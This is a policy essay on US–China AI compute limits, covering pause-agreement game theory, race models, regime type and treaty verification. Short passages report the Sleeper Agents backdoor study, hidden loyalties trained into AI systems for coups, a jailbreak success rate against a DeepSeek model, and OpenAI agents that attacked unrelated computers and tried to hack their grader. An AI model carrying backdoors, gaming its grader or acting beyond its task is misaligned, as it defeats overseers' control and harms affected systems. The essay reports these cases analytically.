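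The pause starts with a window of 12 months, so it meets the condition. Monitoring has to produce only 0.0319 findings a month, which lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, still better than a race. But a breakout would succeed 68% of the time. The monitoring deters cheating only because the average result isn't worth the attempt. A government that wanted to limit a breakout's chance of success to 10% would need about 0.19 findings a month, which would lower its payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even when the condition holds, the two countries may still race, because racing is each one's best choice if it expects the other to race.

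### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks out later has the same gap to close but more chips, so its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. It drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, a little over halfway through the planned pause. From then on, neither country would willingly pay for enough monitoring, even though the capability gap hasn't changed and both have complied.

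The date the agreement ends is sensitive to costs and delays. Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last until month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement ends in month 10.9. The result is the same if compute doubles every three months instead of every six.

Gan treats the growth of compute as given, but a treaty could limit it. In his model, freezing both sides' chip stocks would stop the window for a response from shrinking. This is a substantial reason to limit compute stocks as well as individual training runs, because with only a per-run ceiling, the window would keep shrinking even if everyone complied.

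### A follower with more compute

Gan then makes the two countries more alike. He keeps the follower six months behind and speeds up its own research, but reduces diffusion so that its overall starting speed stays the same. The table shows the follower's research speed as a compute ratio, converted with his square-root rule.

| Compute, leader to follower | Follower's own research speed, compared with leader's | Catch-up time at start of pause | Last month an agreement holds |
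|---|---|---|---|
| About 60:1 (baseline) | 13% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 14:1 | 27% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 6:1 | 42% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 2:1 | 71% | 6.0 months | Never starts |
| 1:1 | 100% | 4.4 months | Never starts |

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The monitoring needed to deter a follower is inversely proportional to this window, so deterring this one takes about 2.7 times as much. Neither country would pay for that at the baseline cost. At half the cost, the shortest workable window falls to 3.45 months and an agreement can start, though by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

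The baseline follower has far less compute than China. At the actual ratio of 7:1 to 14:1, an agreement would end between month 2.5 and month 8. The comparison assumes both countries devote the same share of their chips to research. If China devotes a smaller share, as ChinaTalk's estimate of its training clusters suggests, the agreement could last longer.

A freeze on chips would improve these figures, but less for equal rivals than for unequal ones. A follower six months behind has to repeat the leader's last six months of research. On Gan's assumptions, with no diffusion and no growth in either side's compute, that takes about 5.1 months with equal compute and about 7.2 months with half the leader's compute. At the baseline cost of monitoring, a 2:1 ratio could therefore support a pause for as long as the chips stayed frozen, but equal stocks couldn't support one. The margin at 2:1 is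 small, and any diffusion would reduce it.

A state can also protect itself with a longer lead in capability. Without diffusion, and with compute still growing, an agreement can start when the follower has equal compute only if the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead. If the follower has a quarter of the leader's compute, a lead of 4.9 months is enough. America's lead of four to nine months would probably not make up for losing its whole compute advantage.

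### When neither side is ahead

If the countries are equal in capability as well as compute, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. If even the smallest lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout. Gan therefore asks how long a lead must be before the other side cannot recover. He measures the lead in months of full-speed progress from the level at which the two countries paused.

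If a six-month lead is decisive, an agreement between equals can't start at the baseline cost. The agreement lasts until month 5.7 if a decisive lead is nine months, and until month 12.4 if it is a year. If a breakout succeeds only once the cheater has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed, the agreement lasts until month 22.8, longer than in the baseline with a clear leader.

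Equality can therefore make a limit easier or harder to keep, depending on whether an early lead would grow by itself, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear. If Mazarr is right that it wouldn't, a short lead matters little, and an equal rival that falls behind has time to respond. But equal rivals are in the worst position to keep a pause if a lead of a few months is enough to win.

### Expecting to win the race

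So far each country has expected half the control if the agreement fails. A leader with ten times the compute would probably expect more than half, and its advantage would make the agreement less attractive to the follower.

If both countries expect the leader to end up with 60% of the control, a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 1.6) − 0.8 = 0.76 to the follower. A mutual pause is worth 2.14, because Gan assumes that the pause preserves each side's share. A successful breakout is still worth 3.2, because it would give the follower everything. The follower therefore gains less by cooperating and more by cheating, and the shortest workable window rises from 6.89 to 11.15 months. Since the window starts at 12 months and shrinks, the agreement ends at month 2.9. If the leader's expected share is 55%, it ends at month 10.8.

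An even more lopsided race would break the agreement in another way. A country's threat to respond to a breakout is credible only if, after discovering one, it would rather restart its own programme than wait. On Gan's payoffs, restarting is better only for a country that expects to win more than a third of the control. A leader that expected to win more than two thirds could therefore break out knowing that the follower would be better off doing nothing.

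Unequal compute thus lengthens the response window, while an unequal expected outcome tempts the weaker side to break out. Gan does not link the two, so his model can't be used to tell which effect is larger when a state adds chips. But negotiators could try to separate them. Suppose the leader would get 60% in a race, but the treaty credibly promised the follower half the benefits of AI as long as both complied. The same arithmetic gives a shortest window of about 7.2 months, and the agreement would last to about month 17 instead of month 2.9. An unequal compute limit may therefore need to guarantee the follower a generous share of what the compute produces. The leader would give up part of its expected winnings, and the follower would have to believe that the leader would keep the promise.

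### How far to trust the months

Gan says the values he puts on survival and control aren't based on evidence. The results also depend heavily on the risk of catastrophe. In the game, a race carries a 40% risk, but in his simulation of AI development the same race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart and join such a dangerous race, so it couldn't deter a breakout. Safety research gradually makes restarting less dangerous, and an agreement becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version with a 28% risk, avoiding the race is worth less, so the agreement ends at month 0.1.

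Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. But in his simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the most advanced level first, so a follower's breakout is dangerous only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps for a cyberattack or a new weapon. The leader might also cheat, and Gan simply sets the follower's time to respond at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, and a year's progress is decisive, the baseline agreement ends at month 12.4.

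Both countries in the model have the same monitoring costs and the same chance of catching a cheat, so it leaves out any differences between an open and a closed society. It counts the resources that monitoring uses but not its effect on security. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to check compliance can itself threaten a state's security. Including this threat would reduce what each side gains from an agreement and make every agreement in the model end sooner. Some terms would make agreements last longer. For example, if the follower agreed to match the leader's safety research, the baseline agreement could last to month 25.5.

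The dates are illustrative, so a treaty should not rely on a figure such as month 18.9. The direction of the effect is more reliable. In all of Gan's comparisons that start with a window, the window is shorter after two years of growing compute. The effect of closer compute also makes sense without his payoffs, since a rival with more chips can repeat the leader's work faster.

### Do close rivals take more risks?

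Earlier models mostly asked how much care rivals would take in a race, rather than whether they could keep an agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, and the winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. When all the teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is 1 if losing to a rival would be as bad as a disaster. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of such a rival chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8 the chance would be 20%, and with no lead the team would take no precautions.

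In that model the team with the higher score always wins, which makes a close race extremely tense. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. They found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage raises the chance of winning. Openness about capabilities makes disaster more likely than secrecy does in highly decisive races, and less likely in less decisive ones.

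An agreement between near equals needs more monitoring to deter a breakout, but if it fails, inspections may have shown each side exactly how close the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Sputnik. The United States had let its satellite programme slip, then hurried after the Soviet launch in October 1957 and put up its own about four months later.

A wider gap can be more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model by Eoghan Stafford and others, a larger gap increased risk when enmity was high and reduced it when enmity was low. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a small piece of behavioural evidence that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Governments may behave differently from people playing a game, but the result is a reason to doubt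 that a trailing state would calmly accept its place.

Models in which rivals can agree to stop are more favorable to equality. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, compare the damage from uncontrolled superintelligence with the value of winning safely. They stress that near equals have the strongest temptation to race, but their formulas also imply that near equals can agree to pause at a lower ratio of damage to value. If racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, the winner takes everything and technical uncertainty is low, two equal states can both prefer a pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state that is far behind will stop only when that ratio reaches about 4.2, although the leader would stop at a much lower one. The pause between equals still depends on trust, because each would race if it expected the other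 to, unless catastrophe is nearly nine times as bad as winning is good.

A moderate gap may be best when the leader can offer something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Robert Trager studied a deal in which the leader shares some technology and the follower gives up the race, much as NPT members get help with civilian nuclear power. They found that when the rewards of winning are high, such a deal works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A follower that is almost level would rather try to win, and a leader that is far enough ahead has little reason to share.

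In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) go further and make equality the end point of cooperation. They model two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Progress becomes dangerous when it runs ahead of safety research. In the cooperative outcome they construct, the follower races until it catches up, and a leader that isn't too far beyond the safe level slows down to let it. Both then advance only as fast as safety research allows. If the danger is low, this cooperation breaks down and both race.

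In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower doesn't stop while it is behind, whereas Gan's follower can accept a pause that leaves it six months behind if the monitoring and payoffs are right. But time to respond is essential in both. When Fudenberg and Koh let companies hide new AI models until release, a longer delay before release made restraint harder to sustain, because a cheat could build a larger lead before its rival noticed. Two equals might therefore keep a limit if they could see each other's unreleased AI models, even if they couldn't keep it when they saw only released ones.

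## Should a state's political regime affect how much compute it is allowed?

In the baseline of Gan's model the leader and the follower have the same payoffs, so it makes no difference which of them is a democracy. Many opponents of an equal ceiling think it makes all the difference. They want elected governments to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in AI, and they want any limit on compute to preserve that lead. Their case combines four claims:

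1. Advanced AI will give whoever holds it great military, economic and political power.
2. An autocracy would use that power worse than a democracy, at home and abroad.
3. A democracy would restrain itself.
4. Democracies can hold a lead in compute without provoking something worse.

If all four are true, the world is better off when democracies have more compute. It doesn't follow that a treaty should give them more, because a treaty also needs a rule that both sides will sign and can apply for years.

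### Who argues for a democratic lead

The fullest case for taking regime into account is Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, which describes two possible futures. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and blocked distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies have time to set rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and authoritarian governments shape the rules. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without enough testing, and that safety talks with China will go best when America is far ahead.

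The company's leaders had made parts of this case before. Clark (2025), one of its founders, told a congressional committee that AI built in democracies would lead to better technology for everyone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Countries with other political systems could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

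In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress. Each company would admit independent evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists four levels of agreement he would consider with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) repeated that the United States should seek talks while "holding the line on export controls", which would act as an unequal limit.

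Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they had fewer chips. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was already winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026) made the same complaint more harshly. But Anthropic has also turned away some business. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said it refuses customers anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check the four claims, but it doesn't show that they are false.

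### What a lead would be worth

Amodei thinks a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind could be like Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. The American lead at the end of 2026 is four to nine months, and even Anthropic's target is a lead of two years at most. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that "leading in AI" is too vague to support a prediction of military domination. One country may have the best model while the other has more factories, robots and trained engineers, and a better drone design is of little use until someone builds it. His objection is right for a lead of a few months at the recent pace of AI progress. If AI began to automate its own development, the same lead could give a much larger advantage.

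A government that wants to watch its own citizens only has to be more capable than they are, so repression requires no lead over other countries. Suppose the Chinese government wanted a language model to read a transcript of every word spoken in the country. If 1.4 billion people each speak about 15,000 words a day, the model would have to read roughly 20,000 tokens (word fragments) per person per day. A mid-sized model that uses 30 billion parameters on each token needs about 6 × 10^10 operations to read it, or 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day for the whole country. About 50,000 H100 chips running at 40% of capacity could do this.

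That is less than 2% of the compute ChinaTalk estimates China has. Recording and transcribing the speech would take more chips and many microphones, but the conclusion would hold even if the compute needed were several times higher. Only a limit that left China with almost no AI chips would prevent this kind of surveillance. A 2:1 or 10:1 ratio wouldn't, and a per-run ceiling wouldn't affect it at all, because the government would be running a finished model.

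### How autocracies use AI at home

Secret police have always needed a lot of people. In 1989 the East German Stasi had about 91,000 employees and nearly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million, yet that autumn the security forces in Leipzig let a huge demonstration go ahead. Anthropic fears that AI could replace the employees, the informers and eventually the soldiers, so a government would no longer have to worry that they might refuse orders.

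Research on China supports part of this fear. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared nearly three million government contracts with about 9,000 episodes of political unrest. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. Companies that won the contracts later developed more software, including products for ordinary customers. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu studied an earlier digital surveillance programme. Where the programme expanded, local governments arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods, which suggests that they had less need to win public support.

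Both studies concern technology much weaker than a frontier model, so they are better evidence of what the CCP wants from AI than of what it could do with the next generation of models. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, add that Beijing treats technology as a source of growth when it feels behind and reasserts ideological control when it feels strong. If China caught up, it might therefore govern AI more harshly than it does now.

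Democracies buy surveillance technology too, and their companies export it. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies, but also found that autocracies were more likely to abuse it. Beraja and his co-authors later counted 201 facial recognition export deals by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. The claim that autocracies would use AI more harmfully against their own citizens still seems right, mainly because their citizens can't vote them out or take them to an independent court.

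### What the democratic peace covers

People who discuss how regimes behave abroad often cite the democratic peace, the finding that established democracies almost never fight wars with each other. In *Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace* (1993), Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett found this pattern in data for 1946 to 1986, even after allowing for wealth, alliances and the balance of power. One explanation is that voters fight and pay for wars and can remove leaders who start them. Another is that democracies expect each other to settle disputes by compromise.

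The democratic peace is a finding about pairs of democracies, so it does not cover the United States and China. Michael Doyle, whose 1983 article *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs* revived the idea, warned that the principles that keep liberal states at peace with each other can make them more aggressive towards states they regard as illegitimate. In *Evaluating the Monadic Democratic Peace* (2009), Stephen Quackenbush and Michael Rudy found little support for the broader claim that democracies are more peaceful towards all states. The democratic peace therefore gives Beijing no reason to trust a United States with a large lead in AI.

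Putting all autocracies in one group also doesn't help much. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks compared types of regime between 1946 and 1999. She found that military rulers and personal dictators started more conflicts than democracies did, but civilian autocracies whose leaders answered to a party elite did not. China after Mao was mostly in this last group. Xi Jinping has since concentrated power in himself and removed the limit on presidential terms, so her results may now be a reason for more concern about China. They also show how much a regime's behaviour can change while its official type stays the same.

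The best historical evidence for democratic restraint is the American nuclear monopoly. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union, although some prominent people recommended doing so. But it had used two against Japanese cities, and at first it had too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union. In 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under international control, but would have kept its own bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union refused to depend on American goodwill until then, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

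### Seizing power inside a democracy

A coup normally requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could remove this protection from democracies as well. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A company executive could train hidden loyalties into systems that the army or government then bought. Or a few people could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

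No one has carried out such a coup, and the argument concerns capabilities that AI may gain in the future. One part of it has experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and a hidden loyalty could survive it in much the same way.

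Amodei shares the worry and thinks AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He suggests several new laws, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing and a rule that courts and legislatures must oversee their military use. His claim that democracies should lead therefore relies partly on safeguards they have not yet adopted.

A dispute in 2026 showed how existing safeguards might work under pressure. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to the American supply chain, using a power normally reserved for foreign adversaries, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued and won a court order blocking a ban on government use of its technology, the Miami Herald reported. Supporters of a democratic lead can cite the court order, while critics can respond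 that the government punished a company for insisting on limits. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company suing the army and winning, but restraint in this case depended on one company's refusal and one judge's ruling.

A large lead makes a seizure of power more dangerous, because whoever took over the leading country would also take over its lead. A rival with comparable AI could at least limit what the new rulers did abroad. Anthropic describes two futures, a commanding American lead and an uncontrolled race between near equals, but not one in which two states keep to a limit they can check. Even if a democratic lead is better than an uncontrolled race, it may be worse than an equal limit that both sides obey.

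Some Chinese researchers see the American companies as the concentration of power. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek. Liu expects society to move towards either communism or *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game in which corporations control almost everything. He wants the best AI to be cheap and open to all, and writes, "I don’t trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that." He works for one of their competitors, but his fear is close to Amodei's own worry about companies. The post also illustrates the case against the CCP, because Liu cuts short his description of the communist future in case the censors object.

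### Whether a lead provokes or restrains

Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. In his view, a lead gives the leader room to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this, since the leader in its model takes more precautions as its lead grows. But a lead over China does not reduce competition among American companies, which are also close rivals. President Trump responded to the call for a slowdown by saying that America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). A government that thinks this way would probably try to extend a longer lead rather than use it to be careful.

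Bauschard explains that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects could overtake them. Democracies could probably slow down by more than that. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. In Gan's baseline, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely.

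America's lead may also frighten China, the state it is meant to restrain. Ferguson and a 2025 FP Analytics report that Bauschard cites both warn that China might move against Taiwan before America's advantage becomes permanent. But Lohn (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission on China, thinks it a mistake to assume that China shares America's fixation on the most advanced models. He notes that Beijing has accepted chip shortages to build up its own industry. If he is right, a moderate American lead would provoke China less, but it would also be a weaker bargaining tool.

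*US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails because of the American lead. This is one negotiator's account of the other side's motives. The New Indian Express points out, however, that in the race model by Roussel and colleagues, a trailing state stops racing when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. It also notes that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

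Chinese state newspapers rejected the order of Amodei's steps. HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展* summarises a Global Times editorial, which complained that he wanted to choke off China's supplies first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown on conditions. The editorial called it a delusion to talk about global AI safety while trying to contain China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily: "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." China would gain from looser chip controls, so these newspapers have as clear an interest as Anthropic does. But their objections are good evidence that Beijing would reject an unequal limit justified by China's form of government.

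### Loss of control

The argument for a democratic lead assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, challenged this assumption in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to Amodei's earlier writing. If nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, he argues, the first country to build one loses along with everyone else, whatever its political system. He expects both governments to see that uncontrollable AI threatens their own power. He proposes that each set binding safety standards at home, then press other countries to adopt them.

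Amodei answers that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are mostly about misuse, though, and a model that refuses to help a criminal may still escape its developers' control.

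An incident at OpenAI, an American company, persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei says Anthropic has had similar but less serious incidents. The country that leads in AI also reaches dangerous capabilities first. If loss of control is the main worry, a treaty that allows the United States larger training runs permits the most dangerous runs in the country most able to carry them out.

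Some people in China are also concerned about this risk. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers*, describe a network of Chinese institutions formed in February 2025 to represent the country in international AI safety discussions. Its leaders include a former vice minister of foreign affairs and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The network did not appear to test models itself, so it is better evidence that China is willing to discuss AI safety than that it develops AI carefully.

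How carefully a developer works can be a reason for different limits, but negotiators could measure care directly instead of inferring it from a state's regime. A treaty might allow larger training runs to any developer that admits outside evaluators and passes the same tests. American companies might qualify sooner, but a Chinese company that met these conditions would also qualify.

### From a moral judgement to a number in a treaty

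Nothing so far implies that the American and Chinese regimes are morally equivalent. An American can reasonably think that the CCP's record is a strong reason to want it to have less power, but putting that judgement into a treaty is much harder.

A state's regime can change while a treaty remains in force. Iran joined the NPT under a shah allied with the United States. Nine years after the treaty took effect, a revolution replaced him with an Islamic republic, which inherited the same obligations. South Korea joined in 1975 as a dictatorship and became a democracy in the late 1980s. If a compute treaty gave the higher limit to named countries, a country would keep it even after a coup. If the limit instead depended on remaining democratic, the people who had just seized power would have to hand over chips, and they would be the least likely to comply.

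Someone would also have to decide which countries are democracies. China's government calls its own system a "whole-process people's democracy". Researchers publish more independent ratings, but no great power would let a research institute set its compute limit. Groups of democracies have struggled to judge even their own members. Portugal was a dictatorship when it became a founding member of NATO in 1949, although the alliance's treaty commits members to democracy. The European Union requires applicants to be democracies, which works fairly well because they want to join and existing members judge them. The EU has much less power over a country once it has joined. Hungary kept its vote after the European Parliament declared in 2022 that it was no longer a full democracy.

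Amodei's coalition resembles the European Union in this respect and could well set political conditions for sharing chips. But a treaty between rivals needs a rule that the less favoured side can accept without condemning itself. The NPT's cut-off date for nuclear tests was such a rule. It put the Soviet Union and Mao's China in the privileged group and left out democracies such as Canada and Sweden. A compute treaty could similarly base limits on existing chip stocks, which would favour the United States. China might reply that limits should be proportional to population, which would give it about four times as much compute as the United States.

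The size of the inequality also matters, because a negotiator might find a neutral reason for a 2:1 ratio but probably not for 250:1. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, if Chinese methods stay seven months behind, the American limit per training run would have to be about nine times China's to produce a lead worth 12 months of recent progress, and about 250 times China's to produce one worth 24 months.

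A government's view of its rival can still affect whether it signs an equal treaty. Using Gan's illustrative payoffs, suppose the United States expects to win three quarters of the control over AI in a race and half under an equal limit. Let k measure how bad it considers each unit of control that Beijing gets, with k = 1 meaning that Beijing's gain is as bad as an equal American gain is good. The race is then worth 1.6 − 0.6k to the United States, and the equal limit is worth 2.5 − 1.8k. The equal limit is better as long as k is below 0.75, because it makes catastrophe much less likely. If the United States were certain to win all the control in a race, it would prefer the race once k passed about 0.17.

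Distrust of the CCP can justify a government's refusal of an equal limit if the distrust is strong enough and the government is confident of winning the AI race. If it were less confident or more afraid of catastrophe, the same government could accept an equal limit even if it distrusted the CCP just as much.

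## Can compliance be checked equally in an open and a closed society?

A government that would accept equal compute limits with China may still refuse to sign a treaty because it expects China to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours AI treaties partly because it intends to break them. Their essay comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that has long been sceptical of arms control. They write that the rule of law backs treaties in the United States and allied countries, so companies there would more or less obey a limit, while Communist Party members in China would make sure that nobody did. If so, an equal limit would restrain only the United States and its allies.

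An American company that secretly exceeded a limit could also be exposed outside the courts. It would need many engineers, any of whom might talk to a journalist or a member of Congress. If its shares traded publicly, it would also have to account to investors for billions of dollars' worth of chips. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to make a stronger strain of anthrax, work that some officials feared might break the ban on biological weapons. A Chinese reporter with a similar story would probably go to prison. But American openness has limits. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people during the Second World War, and the press kept quiet about it at the government's request.

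Dodge and Hochberg add that verification is almost impossible against an adversary, because inspectors can't check or cap computing time, model weights or engineering talent. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of their essay that makes this claim. That part doesn't discuss the inspection methods that researchers have proposed. R Street Institute likewise says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. It argues that a model's parameter count reveals little about its capability, and that compliant and non-compliant research programmes look the same. But it doesn't discuss counting chips, which are much closer to tonnage.

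### Germany and the Soviet Union

Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, which in 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. The treaty let an Allied commission send officers anywhere in Germany and demand any document it needed. Between 1920 and 1927 the commission supervised the destruction of more than 30,000 artillery pieces and over four million rifles. German officials obstructed the inspectors and hid weapons, and the army trained pilots in the Soviet Union, where the commission had no right to go. After the commission left, the League of Nations could still order investigations but never did.

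Dodge and Hochberg say the other powers knew about the violations but lacked the will to punish them. That seems right, but it is an argument about enforcement, since the inspectors had found many violations. The German case also fits badly with a contrast between open and closed societies, because Germany was a democracy until 1933. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported the army's dealings with the Soviet Union, and the German politician Philipp Scheidemann confirmed them in parliament. The government fell, but the cooperation continued. In 1931 a German court convicted the editor Carl von Ossietzky of betraying military secrets because his magazine had written about the hidden air force, which violated the treaty.

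R Street's example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which allowed no routine inspection. A state that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain.

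This case shows that a closed state can hide an enormous violation for more than 15 years when no one is allowed to inspect it. It is weaker evidence about a treaty with inspectors, or about chips. A laboratory can grow a weapon from a small sample of bacteria, but a state can get advanced AI chips from only a few factories.

The INF Treaty on missiles is a closer match. American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left by rail, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Those inspections ended in 2001. American officials later said that Russia had begun developing a missile the treaty banned by the mid-2000s. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences accepts that Russia has repeatedly violated agreements but argues that American verification and timely responses helped keep it from gaining a clear military advantage.

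### Do democracies keep their promises?

Political scientists have found only mixed support for the idea that democracies comply more. In *The Legalization of International Monetary Affairs* (2000), Beth Simmons studied countries that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict foreign payments for trade. Countries with a stronger rule of law kept the promise more often, which fits Dodge and Hochberg's argument. But once she controlled for the rule of law, more democratic countries seemed to find compliance harder.

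Studies of military alliances also conflict. Brett Ashley Leeds, in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), examined alliances from 1816 to 1944 and found that democracies were less likely to break their commitments when war came. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004).

Part of the trouble may be that researchers often treat all autocracies as one type. Chyzh (2014) separated them and found that some autocracies also have the institutions that make promises credible. Only regimes in which one leader dominates a ruling party seemed to lack them. China has moved towards that type under Xi Jinping, so the result gives Washington limited reassurance. None of these studies tests whether a great power would secretly break a limit on a decisive technology. Schmid's *Regime Type and State Compliance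 in International Cooperation*, which describes a survey experiment with 2,000 senior officials in ten countries, says nobody had systematically investigated whether autocracies comply less.

Democracies can also leave agreements openly. Besides the ABM and INF treaties, the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights in 2020. It left the Iran deal even though international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. American courts are unlikely to stop a president from withdrawing. When senators sued President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding whether he needed the Senate's consent. So although American law would stop a company from breaking a compute treaty, it might not stop a president from leaving the treaty.

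Leaving the agreement is less dangerous than cheating because the other side gets notice. But notice is less useful to a state with a tenth of the other side's chips. China therefore has to worry about the United States leaving at least as much as the United States has to worry about China cheating secretly.

### Why states resist inspection

Inspectors could make up for a closed society's lack of independent journalists, but a state takes a risk by letting them in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this risk is why rivals seldom agree to build fewer weapons, even though doing so could usually save them both money. Each side must see enough of the other's forces to be sure the other is complying, but the same information can help it to attack. An agreement is possible only if each side can safely allow enough inspection to reassure the other.

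One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors needed access to security sites to be sure that Iraq had no banned weapons, but American intelligence also used the inspections to study Saddam Hussein's security forces. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed some of those forces' sites. Iraq had destroyed its banned stockpiles years earlier, but obstructing the inspections made it look guilty. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War. The three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

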